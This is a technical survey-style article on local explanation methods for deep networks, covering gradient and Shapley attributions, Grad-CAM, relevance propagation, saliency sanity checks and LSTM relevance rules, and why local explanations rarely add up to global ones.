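# Local Explanations of Deep Networks by Architecture, and Why They Rarely Become Global Explanations

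## What does a local explanation say, and what would a global one have to say?

A local explanation of a machine-learning model explains why the model gave its output for one particular input, such as why it labelled a photograph "fireboat" or turned down a loan application. A global explanation describes how the model behaves or computes over all inputs of interest. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make opaque models understandable to people. Such work predates its current popularity, and Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite methods from 1992 for visualising the decision surfaces of neural networks.

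A deep network is a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training on examples. Nobody writes down its decision rule, and high accuracy does not guarantee that the rule is sensible. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a well-known case in which networks beat traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would fare badly. But in the training data, patients with asthma died less often than others, because doctors knew they were in greater danger and treated them faster. A model that relies on this pattern has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the intended task.

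### One prediction, one number per input part

A network can be written as a function f of an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), whose parts may be pixels, words or columns of a table. A classifier computes a score for each class, but an explanation concerns only one of these scores, usually the predicted class's, so f(x) here is a single number. An attribution gives each part xᵢ a score φᵢ for its contribution to f(x). An attribution drawn over an image is called a heatmap or saliency map.

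"Contribution" can mean several things, even in a linear model with no neural network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be f(x) = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital will be $115,000.

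The gradient of f lists how fast the output rises with each input, here 1.05 and 10. The investor can use it to decide where to put the next dollar. To find how much each investment contributed to the 115,000, the investor multiplies each slope by the amount invested and gets 105,000 and 10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as 1,000). The first input now ranks above the second, the reverse of their order by slope. This product is called gradient times input, and it is among the simplest attribution methods for networks. Backpropagation computes the slopes, using the same backward pass through the layers as training.

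These two figures compare the investor with somebody who invested nothing. The reference input in such a comparison is the baseline, written x′. Suppose that the average investor puts in 80,000 and 2,000 dollars and so ends with 104,000. Against that baseline the contributions are 1.05 × 20,000 = 21,000 and 10 × (−1,000) = −10,000. The investment that contributed 10,000 compared with nothing has cost 10,000 compared with the average, and both figures are correct. Each pair also adds up to the difference it is meant to explain, 115,000 − 0 in one case and 115,000 − 104,000 in the other. This property is completeness:

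$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. Without it, the scores only give an ordering. But the meaning is always relative to the baseline x′, and a careless choice of x′ can mislead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a linear model that has a column for a person's sex. With an all-zero baseline, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the man is the same and the models are equivalent. With the average as the baseline, the coding doesn't affect the attribution.

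In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere. In a network they change from point to point, and gradient times input can then miss the whole effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. This f climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the attribution is 0, although moving the input from 0 to 2 has changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

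$$\varphi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, which covers the usual ones. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral, and the usual baseline for images is a black picture. For the investor, the slope is constant, so the result against the average investor is again 21,000 and −10,000.

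Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output moves at each step. For the investor, switching x₁ first takes the output from 104,000 to 125,000, and x₂ then takes it to 115,000. In the opposite order the output goes to 94,000 and then to 115,000. In a linear model the order makes no difference, and in other models it does, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With N as the set of n features and v(S) as the output when only the features in S are present, this average is

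$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so the number of terms needed to compute it exactly doubles with each feature added. Lundberg and Lee popularized the idea under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that, for a fixed v, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the attributions account for the full output, an absent feature gets 0, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

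SHAP's conditional definition handles absent features by taking the model's expected output given the features that are present. This is hard to compute, so many implementations fill the gaps with values drawn as if the features were independent. The choice can affect which features appear important. Chen and his co-authors describe a mortality model that does not use body-mass index at all. Under the conditional definition, body-mass index still receives high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which do influence the prediction.

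*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which does not need gradients. LIME cuts the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off. It then runs the model f on every copy and fits a small linear model g to the outputs, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. It picks the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g against f, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the attribution. For the investor, if "off" means the average amount and there is no complexity penalty, the fit is 104,000 + 21,000·z₁ − 10,000·z₂, where each z is 1 for on and 0 for off.

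Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the decisive words. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. But LIME's explanations are limited by which parts of the input it switches on and off. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", switching patches of the image on and off won't reveal that rule.

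So the methods agree in the investor example, and Ancona and colleagues prove that several gradient-based methods and one-at-a-time occlusion coincide on every linear model. They stop agreeing when features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take f(x) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ with baseline (0, 0), but gives them 0 and 1 with baseline (1, 0). Gradient times input gives 1 and 1, which adds up to twice the change in output. Methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Both attributions add up to the full change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat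 subjective". Camburu points out more generally that a single prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its features, even when the model is trivial.

### What access to the internals buys

LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. So is Kernel SHAP, a version of LIME whose weights Lundberg and Lee chose so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values. Because such methods work on any model, researchers can compare quite different models with one tool, an advantage that Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) stress in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. But the methods need many model runs, one for each altered copy of the input, and a different sample of copies gives a somewhat different answer. Hardware has since improved, but in 2016 LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's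 image classifier.

An architecture-specific method uses the internal structure of one kind of network, such as the feature maps of an image classifier or the attention weights of a language model. Relevance propagation, for instance, uses fixed rules to pass the output score back through the layers to the input. It computes the attributions of all pixels in one forward and one backward pass, whereas Ancona and his co-authors cite an occlusion method that could take hours for a single image. Access to the internals can also allow exact calculation instead of sampling. The clearest example comes from ensembles of decision trees rather than networks. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for these ensembles, against a fixed set of baselines, in time proportional to the size of the trees. For deep networks, the gain is mostly speed, and fast methods such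 as Deep SHAP usually only approximate Shapley values.

Methods that rely on a network's internal structure transfer less well to other architectures. DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, satisfies completeness in ordinary feed-forward networks but not in recurrent networks whose gates multiply two signals. Both methods can also give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input, because the results depend on how each network is built. Sundararajan and his co-authors count this as a defect. It is one if the goal is to explain the function f, but an explanation of how a particular network computes f should depend partly on its wiring. Integrated Gradients falls between the two groups, since it needs gradients from inside the model but works on any differentiable network and depends only on f.

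### Three things called a global explanation

Many authors use "global explanation" for a ranking of features by their importance over a whole dataset. In a linear model, the coefficients can serve as this ranking. For other models, it is common to average the absolute SHAP values over many inputs, while the SAGE method divides the model's overall predictive performance among the features. A pathologist can use a ranking to check whether a tumour classifier relies on clinically important tissue features, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends. But the pathologist cannot use it to predict what the classifier will do with the next slide, because a ranking contains no thresholds or interactions. A ranking is also ambiguous, as in the investor's case, where the second investment ranks highest by coefficient but the first ranks highest by amount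 contributed.

Other authors use "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts the output of f. *ReasonX* (2026) trains a decision tree on the network's predicted labels instead of the true labels. The tree is a global surrogate if it is trained on the whole dataset, and a local one if it is trained on artificial neighbours of one input, in which case it is valid only near that input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) similarly learns logical rules from a network's predictions of which recipes a user would prefer. It treats both local and global explanations as simple models that are accurate on a region of inputs, differing only in the region. A reader with a good surrogate can predict the network's answer by hand and check the rules for unfair ones. But a tree can match a network's answers without sharing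 any of its intermediate steps.

In the most demanding sense, a global explanation describes the network's internal mechanism: what the layers and individual units compute, and how they combine. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses "global" in this sense and gives the example of Network Dissection, which measures how well hidden units match concepts that people recognise. With a complete description, an engineer could predict how the network would behave after a change to one component, or on inputs unlike any in the test set, and could find the part responsible for a fault. A ranking doesn't make any of this possible, and a surrogate is reliable only in the region where someone has checked it.

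Papers do not always use "local" and "global" in these senses. Ancona and colleagues call gradient times input a "global attribution method" because it measures an effect relative to a baseline rather than the effect of a tiny change. It still explains one prediction at a time, so it is local in the usual sense. *GnnXemplar* (2025), on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, uses "global" to mean one explanation per class. "Semi-global" is a better term for an explanation that holds for a class, a subgroup or a region of inputs.

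Fidelity and coverage help to compare all of these. Fidelity is how well an explanation reproduces what the model does, right or wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the explanation applies. Suppose the rule is "income above 50,000 dollars means approval" and 400 of 1,000 loan applicants earn more than that. The rule's coverage is 40%. If the model approves 380 of the 400, the rule's fidelity on the covered cases is 95%, whether or not those people repay. Neither number can replace the other, and high coverage does not make a set of explanations a surrogate. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) builds its explanations of image classifiers from local ones and measures their coverage, but states that they are not surrogates because the same explanation might hold for several classes.

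Carrillo and his co-authors describe a natural progression from understanding single predictions to understanding groups of predictions, then parts of the model, then the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters near one input may not matter overall. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model. Income may determine the decision for one applicant regardless of age, but income alone may be a poor guide to decisions across all applicants if the model relies on combinations of features.

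In the investor's model, going from a local explanation to a global one is trivial because the slopes are the same everywhere, so the gradient and output at one input give the entire function. The one-ReLU example lacks this property, since its slope is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 2, and a deep network contains a great many such bends. What has to be true of a network and its local explanations for many of those explanations together to yield a ranking that holds across inputs, a substitute that predicts the network's output, or a description of its mechanism?

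## How are convolutional image classifiers explained one image at a time?

Whether local explanations can be combined into a global one depends on what each contains. For an image classifier, a local explanation is usually a heatmap, and the best-known heatmap methods were developed for convolutional networks.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, and a ReLU turns negative sums into 0. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps, which gradually shrink. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels ends up as a stack of 7 × 7 maps. These maps still keep the image's layout, and each cell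 corresponds to a patch of about 32 × 32 pixels, so even a layer near the output shows roughly where in the image something mattered.

### Following the gradient back to the pixels

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. It computes the slope of the class score with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and the saliency map usually shows the largest absolute value.

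These maps tend to look grainy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, an older 16-layer network. The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the score for "barbell". This happens because ReLUs put bends in the function, and the number of bends can grow exponentially with depth. The gradient of a deep network therefore resembles white noise, an effect known as shattered gradients. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

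Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to 0. Suppose three ReLUs had the inputs 2, 5 and −1, and the gradients 0.4, −0.7 and 0.9 arrive from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes down 0.4, −0.7 and 0, and guided backpropagation passes down 0.4, 0 and 0. After many layers, the map shows crisp outlines of objects. However, the map is no longer the gradient of the class score, and crisp outlines are not evidence that the explanation is correct.

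### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues proposed, stops at the last feature maps instead of going all the way back to the pixels. It needs a network that ends in a particular way: the network averages each final feature map to a single number, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. A weighted sum of averages is also the average of a weighted sum. With Aᵏ as the k-th feature map, Z as its number of cells and wₖ as the weight of map k for class c, and leaving out the constant term,

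$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the heatmap. Each cell holds that location's share of the score, up to the factor Z.

Many networks do not end this way. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, replaces the weights wₖ with the average slope of the class score over each map, which any differentiable network provides:

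$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are two final feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.6\\0&1.0\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

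The bottom-right corner counts most for the class. The top-right corner has the strongest activation, 3, but counts against the class. In the finished heatmap it gets a 0, the same as the bottom-left corner, which had no activation. Grad-CAM therefore shows only evidence for the class, and the sum of its cells no longer has a specific meaning.

Grad-CAM then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph, which produces its typical soft blobs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) names this low resolution as a limit on the usefulness of most CAM methods. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the blob by the guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail, and Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients cell by cell so that the map can highlight several objects of one class. These methods all depend on feature maps with the image's layout, which vision transformers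 do not provide in the same form.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the class score as a fixed amount to share out. The output neuron starts with all of it. Each neuron then distributes its relevance R among the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The conservation principle requires that nothing appear or vanish on the way:

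$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

Here j indexes the neurons of one layer and k those of the layer above. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out.

The rules differ in how a neuron divides its relevance. Let aⱼ be the activation of the lower neuron j and wⱼₖ the weight from j to k. Neuron k computes the sum zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ, and the basic rule pays each input in proportion to its term in that sum:

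$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

In a small example, a layer has two inputs, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, which feed two neurons. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 2 − 1 = 1. The second has weights 0.5 and 2, so its sum is 1 + 2 = 3. If the output is the total of both neurons, it is 4, and the neurons have relevance 1 and 3. Of the first neuron's relevance, 2 goes to a₁ and −1 to a₂. Of the second's, 1 goes to a₁ and 2 to a₂. So a₁ has relevance 3 and a₂ has relevance 1, which add up to the output of 4.

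Gradient times input gives the same result here, since the slopes are 1.5 and 1, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 3 and 1. In a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch), the basic rule and gradient times input always agree. Using the basic rule everywhere therefore brings back the noise of shattered gradients.

Division causes a further problem. If a neuron's inputs contribute 2 and −1.99, its sum is 0.01, and the basic rule pays them 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

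$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

With ε = 0.1, the shares in that example shrink to about 18 and −18 times the relevance. But the denominator is now larger than the sum of the numerators, so some relevance disappears and conservation holds only approximately. Bias terms, the constants that most neurons add to their sums, can absorb relevance too.

The gamma rule instead favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, it approaches a rule that pays out relevance only to inputs with positive contributions, known as the z⁺ rule. The αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1, and it equals the z⁺ rule when β = 0. In the small layer above, the rules give these results (an ε of 1 is far too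 large for real use but makes the loss visible):

| Rule | Relevance of a₁ | Relevance of a₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| z⁺ (positive only) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Practitioners mix the rules because the layers differ. The gamma rule suits the lower convolutional layers, where robustness to noise matters most, and the basic or epsilon rule suits the layers nearer the output. Pixels get their own rule because they are values within a known range rather than ReLU outputs. One recipe for VGG-16 lowers γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and uses the basic rule in the final dense layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. The user chooses the settings, and as the table shows, this choice can determine whether two inputs appear equally important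 or one appears three times as important as the other.

Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each patch.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

By 2018 there were many methods for making saliency maps but no good way to choose among them, and people often judged a map by whether it looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed that a map should at least change when someone replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't explain it.

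They mainly tested Inception v3, an image classifier that they divided into 17 blocks. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the output layer, then the block below it as well, and so on down to the block nearest the input, comparing each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. In a third, they shuffled the training labels and trained small networks on images of digits and clothing until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing that carries over to new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

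Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps passed because they changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, and the absolute values still correlated with the original map. But the signs were scrambled almost immediately, and the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

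Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. They explained why for a network with one 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are on. This pattern is uniform in flat regions and changes at edges, so the gradient does too. Someone who sees a bird's edges highlighted may take the heatmap as confirmation that the network recognised a bird.

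In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the code behind the 2018 guided-backpropagation maps that had kept the maps identical even when early layers were random. Guided backpropagation still failed in their own run, where the maps did not change when they randomised the last layer. They found the same insensitivity in most versions of relevance propagation and proved why it occurs for the z⁺ rule.

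Under the z⁺ rule, passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix of non-negative shares. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), then (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after five layers both are (0.500, 0.500) to three decimals. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, long products of non-negative matrices converge to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The lower layers then determine the pattern of the heatmap, and the last layer, which decides between cat and dog, can only scale it. Rules that allow negative shares can preserve the differences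 between explanations.

In VGG-16, the z⁺ explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph were practically identical. Sixt and colleagues compared the maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images, using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The basic rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not converge. DeepLIFT did converge when they switched off that interaction. Gradients, Grad-CAM and methods that treat the network as a black box are not affected.

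Using different rules in different layers helped only partly. With the basic rule in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the layers below, the maps for VGG-16 did change when the weights were randomized, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions. The problem remained on ResNet-50. The proof does not cover the gamma rule, which lets some negative shares through.

### The dispute over the test

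In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), objected to using randomisation tests to rank explanation methods. They took the 30 regions of an image that each method scored highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and measured how fast the class score fell, averaging over 1,000 photographs. The score should fall quickly if a method's map highlights what the network relies on. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

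One reason is that the test measures change with SSIM, which contains a factor for how much two maps vary together. For two maps of pure noise, this factor is zero on average, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success in the test.

Another reason is that a partly randomised network still keeps some of its original layers. If the early layers do not react to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for this: if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of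 contributing more to a positive sum. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so there was good reason for the map to stay the same.

They still accept the requirement that a map must change when the model does, but only as a yes-or-no check. That seems right, and it does not weaken the strongest finding of Sixt and colleagues, that the maps for two different classes can be identical. That comparison involves no random weights, and noise cannot explain why two maps are identical. Success in the blurring test does not show that a map explains the choice of class. As Sixt and colleagues point out, ImageNet, the standard collection of test photographs, has a single object class per image, so a map of whatever the early layers react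 to will usually cover the right object. Such a map can show where the network's evidence is without showing why the answer was "cat" and not "dog". *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that maps from the modified backward rules represent the input information that the network used, and should not be read as scores of the inputs.

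Other replies concerned how researchers ran the test. Binder and colleagues cite a note in which Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, report that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task. It used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random model, so both plain and guided backpropagation passed. This does not necessarily conflict with the other results, because training on a different task also changes the early layers, while randomising from the top leaves them unchanged until late in the process.

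*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples, so that noise in a method's maps improves its score less. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the explanation becomes more complex when the model is randomised.

### Recent comparisons

Recent papers still use the randomisation test, mostly as one check among several. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a crop-disease classifier using 40 images. Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals after the final classification layer was randomised, and between 0.15 and 0.18 when most of the network was random. SmoothGrad maps stayed at 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 with one more block randomised, before dropping to between 0.20 and 0.32. SmoothGrad had looked sensitive to randomisation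 in 2018, but it partly failed the test on this network. The old weakness also persists in a new variant of relevance propagation, SplitLRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces it, reports that its maps barely change when the last three layers of VGG-16 are randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

*DeepFaith* (2025) compared methods on ten measures of faithfulness. In one of its ImageNet comparisons, occlusion had a mean rank of 6.5, LIME 8.1, Kernel SHAP 10.9, gradient saliency 11.0 and gradient times input 12.3, where lower is better. The slow methods that rerun the network ranked ahead of the fast ones that use its internals. Gradient saliency stayed near 11 on the other ImageNet models. The paper's own method ranked best, at 2.9, which is a reason for some caution. The average also hides that this method did much worse than occlusion and LIME on insertion, a measure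 that restores the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how fast the prediction returns.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can outperform every other method tested at locating the relevant part of an image, although how well a method works can vary with the architecture. Samek and colleagues had also found that LRP works better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, whose structure suits it less.

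Grad-CAM is still common in applied work, where it usually beats a random map, but by very different margins. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) restored pixels to a blurred image in the order of their Grad-CAM scores, and the predicted-class probability averaged 0.888 during the restoration, against 0.605 for a random order. A heatmap adds little when almost any part of a leaf is enough for the diagnosis. For the plant-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026), the same test gave 0.932 against 0.902.

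*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results of these tests depend on the size of the removed patches, on what replaces them, and on whether one tracks the predicted class or the true one. Removing pixels can also cause errors that aren't due to lost evidence. When Samek and colleagues took a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog and deleted the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, the score collapsed although the dog looked almost intact. No benchmark has ground truth, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network used.

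### Positions without names

Each method produces a grid of numbers over one image. Suppose a heatmap for "elephant" is bright on the animal's flank. The network may have responded to the skin's texture, its colour or the curve of the belly, and the heatmap would be equally bright in each case. The difference matters because convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. Sixt and colleagues describe experiments by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks labelled a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

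Pixel positions also don't correspond between images. The pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show skin in one photograph and sky in the next, so comparing two heatmaps by position doesn't reveal whether the classifier relied on the same features in both images. A plain heatmap contains only positions and scores, and the viewer has to identify what the highlighted pixels show. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by clustering many heatmaps or by tracing the relevance that passes through one concept at a time.

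## How are recurrent and state-space models explained on sequences?

Sequence models are built to capture how a word's effect depends on the words around it. This makes explanations of text harder to compare across inputs than they seem, even though a word, unlike a pixel position in a photograph, keeps its identity from one input to the next. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a review or hourly sensor readings, one element at a time. After each element it updates its state, a list of numbers that is all it carries forward, and it makes its prediction from the last state.

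The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was a standard recurrent network for text before transformers. It keeps a memory c, which it updates at each step t:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here h is the state and g is the new content, which the network computes from the current word and the previous state. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much passes through. A forget gate f of 0.5 keeps half of the old memory, and an input gate i of 0.8 lets in 80% of the new content.

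### Dividing relevance between a gate and its signal

Relevance propagation credits each input in proportion to its term in a sum, but a product has no such terms. If the signal is −0.5 and the gate is 0.8, their product is −0.4. Setting either factor to 0 would make the product 0, so either could be credited with the whole −0.4. Gradient times input credits both with the full amount, so the total is twice what it should be.

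*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that the gate has already scaled the signal in the forward pass. For example, a gate of 0.1 would shrink a signal of −0.5 to −0.05, and the layers above would then send back less relevance.

Suppose a memory cell has an old value of 2, a forget gate of 0.5, new content of −0.5 and an input gate of 0.8. Its new value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the cell's relevance is also 0.6, the basic rule for sums gives 1.0 to the first product and −0.4 to the second. The gate rule then passes the 1.0 to the old memory, and through it to earlier words, and the −0.4 to the new content. Both gates get 0, and the total is still 0.6.

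Arras and her co-authors applied the rule to an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. Deleting the most relevant words first lowered accuracy faster than deleting words at random or by their squared gradient. The heatmaps also showed how context changes a word's role. For example, "n't" counted as evidence against "very negative" in "do n't waste your money", but as evidence for it when followed by "worth" or "funny". Averaging over many sentences could therefore hide a strong effect of "n't".

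Other researchers proposed different rules for dividing the relevance, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared them. The table applies each rule to the gate of 0.8 and the signal of −0.5, with a relevance of −0.4 to divide between them. The last column comes from the paper's test on the same review classifier. It gives the loss of accuracy after deleting up to three words per sentence, scaled so that random deletion scores 0 and deletion by occlusion scores 100.

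| Rule | Gate | Signal | Total | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 66 |
| Proportional to the values | −1.07 | 0.67 | −0.40 | 15 |
| Proportional to absolute values | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −1 |
| Half each | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −3 |
| All to the signal | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 97 |

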